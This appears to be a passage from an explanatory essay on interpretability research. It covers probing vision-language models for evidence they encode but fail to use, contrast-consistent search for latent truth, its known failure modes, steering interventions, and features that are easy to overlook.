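Shahgir and colleagues do not cite Harnad, but their result bears on his distinction. These models could often report a comparison only when they could name the things compared, much as the Haskins researchers had assumed about listeners and consonants. This does not refute Harnad, because the models' internal vectors supported the comparison without any name, but the models lacked a way to turn it into an answer.

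These models are small. Outsiders cannot read the activations of the leading commercial models, so they can only study the answers. In *BabyVision* (2026), a set of visual tasks that require little language, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7% in January 2026, while people scored 94.1%. The paper attributes the gap to a "verbalization bottleneck" that discards whatever is hard to describe. This explanation is consistent with the squiggle experiment, but a low score alone is not enough to determine where in the model the information was lost.

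### How often evidence goes unused

If a model calls a red traffic light green, either its activations did not encode the red or the model failed to use that information. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often each happens when models answer questions about an object's colour, material or shape.

The probe uses the vectors for the object's part of the picture to rank the words in the model's vocabulary, and checks whether "red" ranks above other colours. It does this at every layer and combines the scores. The vectors cannot depend on the question, because the model processes the picture first.

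The probe makes mistakes, so the researchers worked out how far these could mislead them. They altered each picture to make the evidence harder to see, for instance by blurring the object. They assumed that the probe would report "no evidence" at least as often when the evidence was truly absent as it did for these altered pictures. Take some invented figures. The probe finds no evidence in 20% of the model's errors, and in 80% of them after blurring. If u is the share of errors in which the evidence was truly absent, the probe must report "no evidence" in at least 0.8u of all errors. So 0.8u cannot exceed 0.2, and u is at most 25%. At least 75% of the errors then occurred although the evidence was there. In general,

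share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − (share with none detected) / (share with none detected after blurring).

This lower limit was 77.5% of errors for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 61.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The figures depend on the assumption about altered pictures, which nobody can check directly, but an intervention by Veikherman and colleagues supports them. Increasing the model's attention to the relevant object corrected errors twice as often where the probe had found evidence as where it had not.

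Counting shows a similar gap. In *RepProbe* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B counted repeated actions in videos and was off by 7.88 on average, while a linear probe of the state from which the model produces its next word was off by only 3.05. The paper argues that the fault must lie in the output, because the model's last step is also linear and could have read the same count. The last step could have done so, but it has to serve every word the model produces, whereas the probe was trained on 1,000 videos specifically to count.

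*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) trains separate probes for the true number of objects and for the number the model will give. Probe accuracy peaked in earlier layers for the true number than for the model's answer. This suggests that the models represented the correct count before computing their answer.

### Looking for truth without labels

A language model can repeat a common misconception even if its activations distinguish the misconception from the facts. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to look for such a distinction. They trained a probe without labels for which statements were true, relying on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

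Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

1. Write each question with both possible answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions, and remove the average difference between texts ending in "Yes" and texts ending in "No".
3. Train a probe to give each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", while keeping the following sum small:

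[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from giving everything a probability of 0.5. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, for example, the two terms add up to 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that reverses true and false can satisfy the condition equally well, so the researchers checked some known answers to decide which end of the scale meant "true".

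Burns and colleagues expected few other features in a language model to be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no property of a question can satisfy the condition perfectly. Suppose a probe answers "yes" to every question about animals and "no" to every other question:

| Question | Truth: p⁺, p⁻ | "About an animal": p⁺, p⁻ |
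|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are cats reptiles? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is gold a metal? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is gold a gas? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

For both probes, the two probabilities in every row add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so both probes get a perfect score. Like the results on reasoning shortcuts, the proof shows that the condition permits unintended solutions, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A linear probe may also be unable to represent some of these properties.

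Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues show that probes trained without labels can pick up a distinction other than the intended one. They gave the language model Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended half the prompts with the word "Banana" and half with "Shed", at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of them instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Other methods that work without labels failed in the same way.

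In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. In another version, Alice deliberately gave wrong answers about companies but correct ones about everything else. Nearly half the probes then predicted the wrong answer for a new text about a company, before Alice had said anything about that text.

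Farquhar and colleagues doubt that stricter conditions would solve the problem. One such condition is that "A and B" never be more probable than "A" alone. The beliefs of any reasonably consistent person would meet it, and a language model needs to represent other people's beliefs to predict what they write.

A probe trained with correct labels did well in all these experiments, but it may not work on new kinds of statement. Labels for easy statements, like the ratings used in fine-tuning, do not separate what is true from what most people believe, so the probe may have learned to detect either.

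### Changing the feature and separating the rivals

Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by altering the feature and seeing whether the answer changes. In steering, they add a vector to the model's activations, such as the average difference between its activations for pictures of blue things and for pictures of red things. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* reports that this made models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families treat a red flower as blue. The more two concepts' vectors overlapped, the more often certain errors occurred.

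Another kind of intervention directs the model towards the represented feature without changing the feature itself. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, masked the less relevant parts of pictures and improved the accuracy of several families of models without retraining them. This is good evidence that the models had not been using some useful information.

Steering shows that a direction affects the answer, but not what the direction stands for. In the collection where horses always stand on grass, the model itself may have learned to call anything on grass a horse. Adding the "horse" direction while the model processes a picture of a mule would then change the answer to "horse", even though the direction stands for grass. To discover this, the researcher needs pictures of mules on grass and horses in stables.

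Farquhar and colleagues built such cases when they separated Alice's opinion from the review. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) does something similar with well-known optical illusions. A model may say that two lines are equal because it compared them or because it has read that they are equal in this illusion. Altering the picture so that the lines differ in length helps distinguish these explanations. Many models kept their old answer after such changes.

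These tests can exclude only the rival explanations that someone has thought of. After the banana experiment, Farquhar and colleagues pointed out that the probe in their Alice experiment might detect only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than represent her opinion.

### Features that are easy to overlook

Researchers can only intervene on features they have found, and some features are much easier to find than others. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to compute two properties of its input, one simple and one complicated. The network learned both perfectly, but in the layer just before the output, the simple property accounted for over 50% of the variation in the activations and the complicated one for only about 5%.

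A probe trained with labels for the complicated property could still find it, because the network's last step does. But a method that looks for the most prominent differences would probably miss it. Similarity comparisons could also mislead. The network looked very similar to one trained on the simple property alone and very different from one trained on the complicated property alone, although it had learned both tasks equally well.

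One reason is that networks tend to learn simple features first. Another is that a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways. To compute XOR, one network might calculate whether at least one bit is 1 and whether both are, while another might calculate whether only the first bit is 1 and whether only the second is. Both can give the right answer every time, but the first network's two intermediate values are the same for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the second's are the same for (0, 0) and (1, 1). In Harnad's terms, the networks identify the same classes but differ in which inputs they could discriminate at that intermediate stage. Lampinen and colleagues don't cite Harnad, so this reading is an inference too.

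Their extreme case is homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. A system that worked this way could use a concept correctly at every step without any ordinary probe detecting it. The technique is too slow for most uses, and trained networks usually have much simpler representations, but it shows that a feature can be useful even if ordinary probes can't read it.

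Interventions can hide features as well. A strong change to one feature may overwhelm the effect of another, so researchers may mistake one of several causes of an answer for the only one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing a system's behaviour as fully as possible across varied situations. If the known features cannot explain some of that behaviour, there are other features still to be found.
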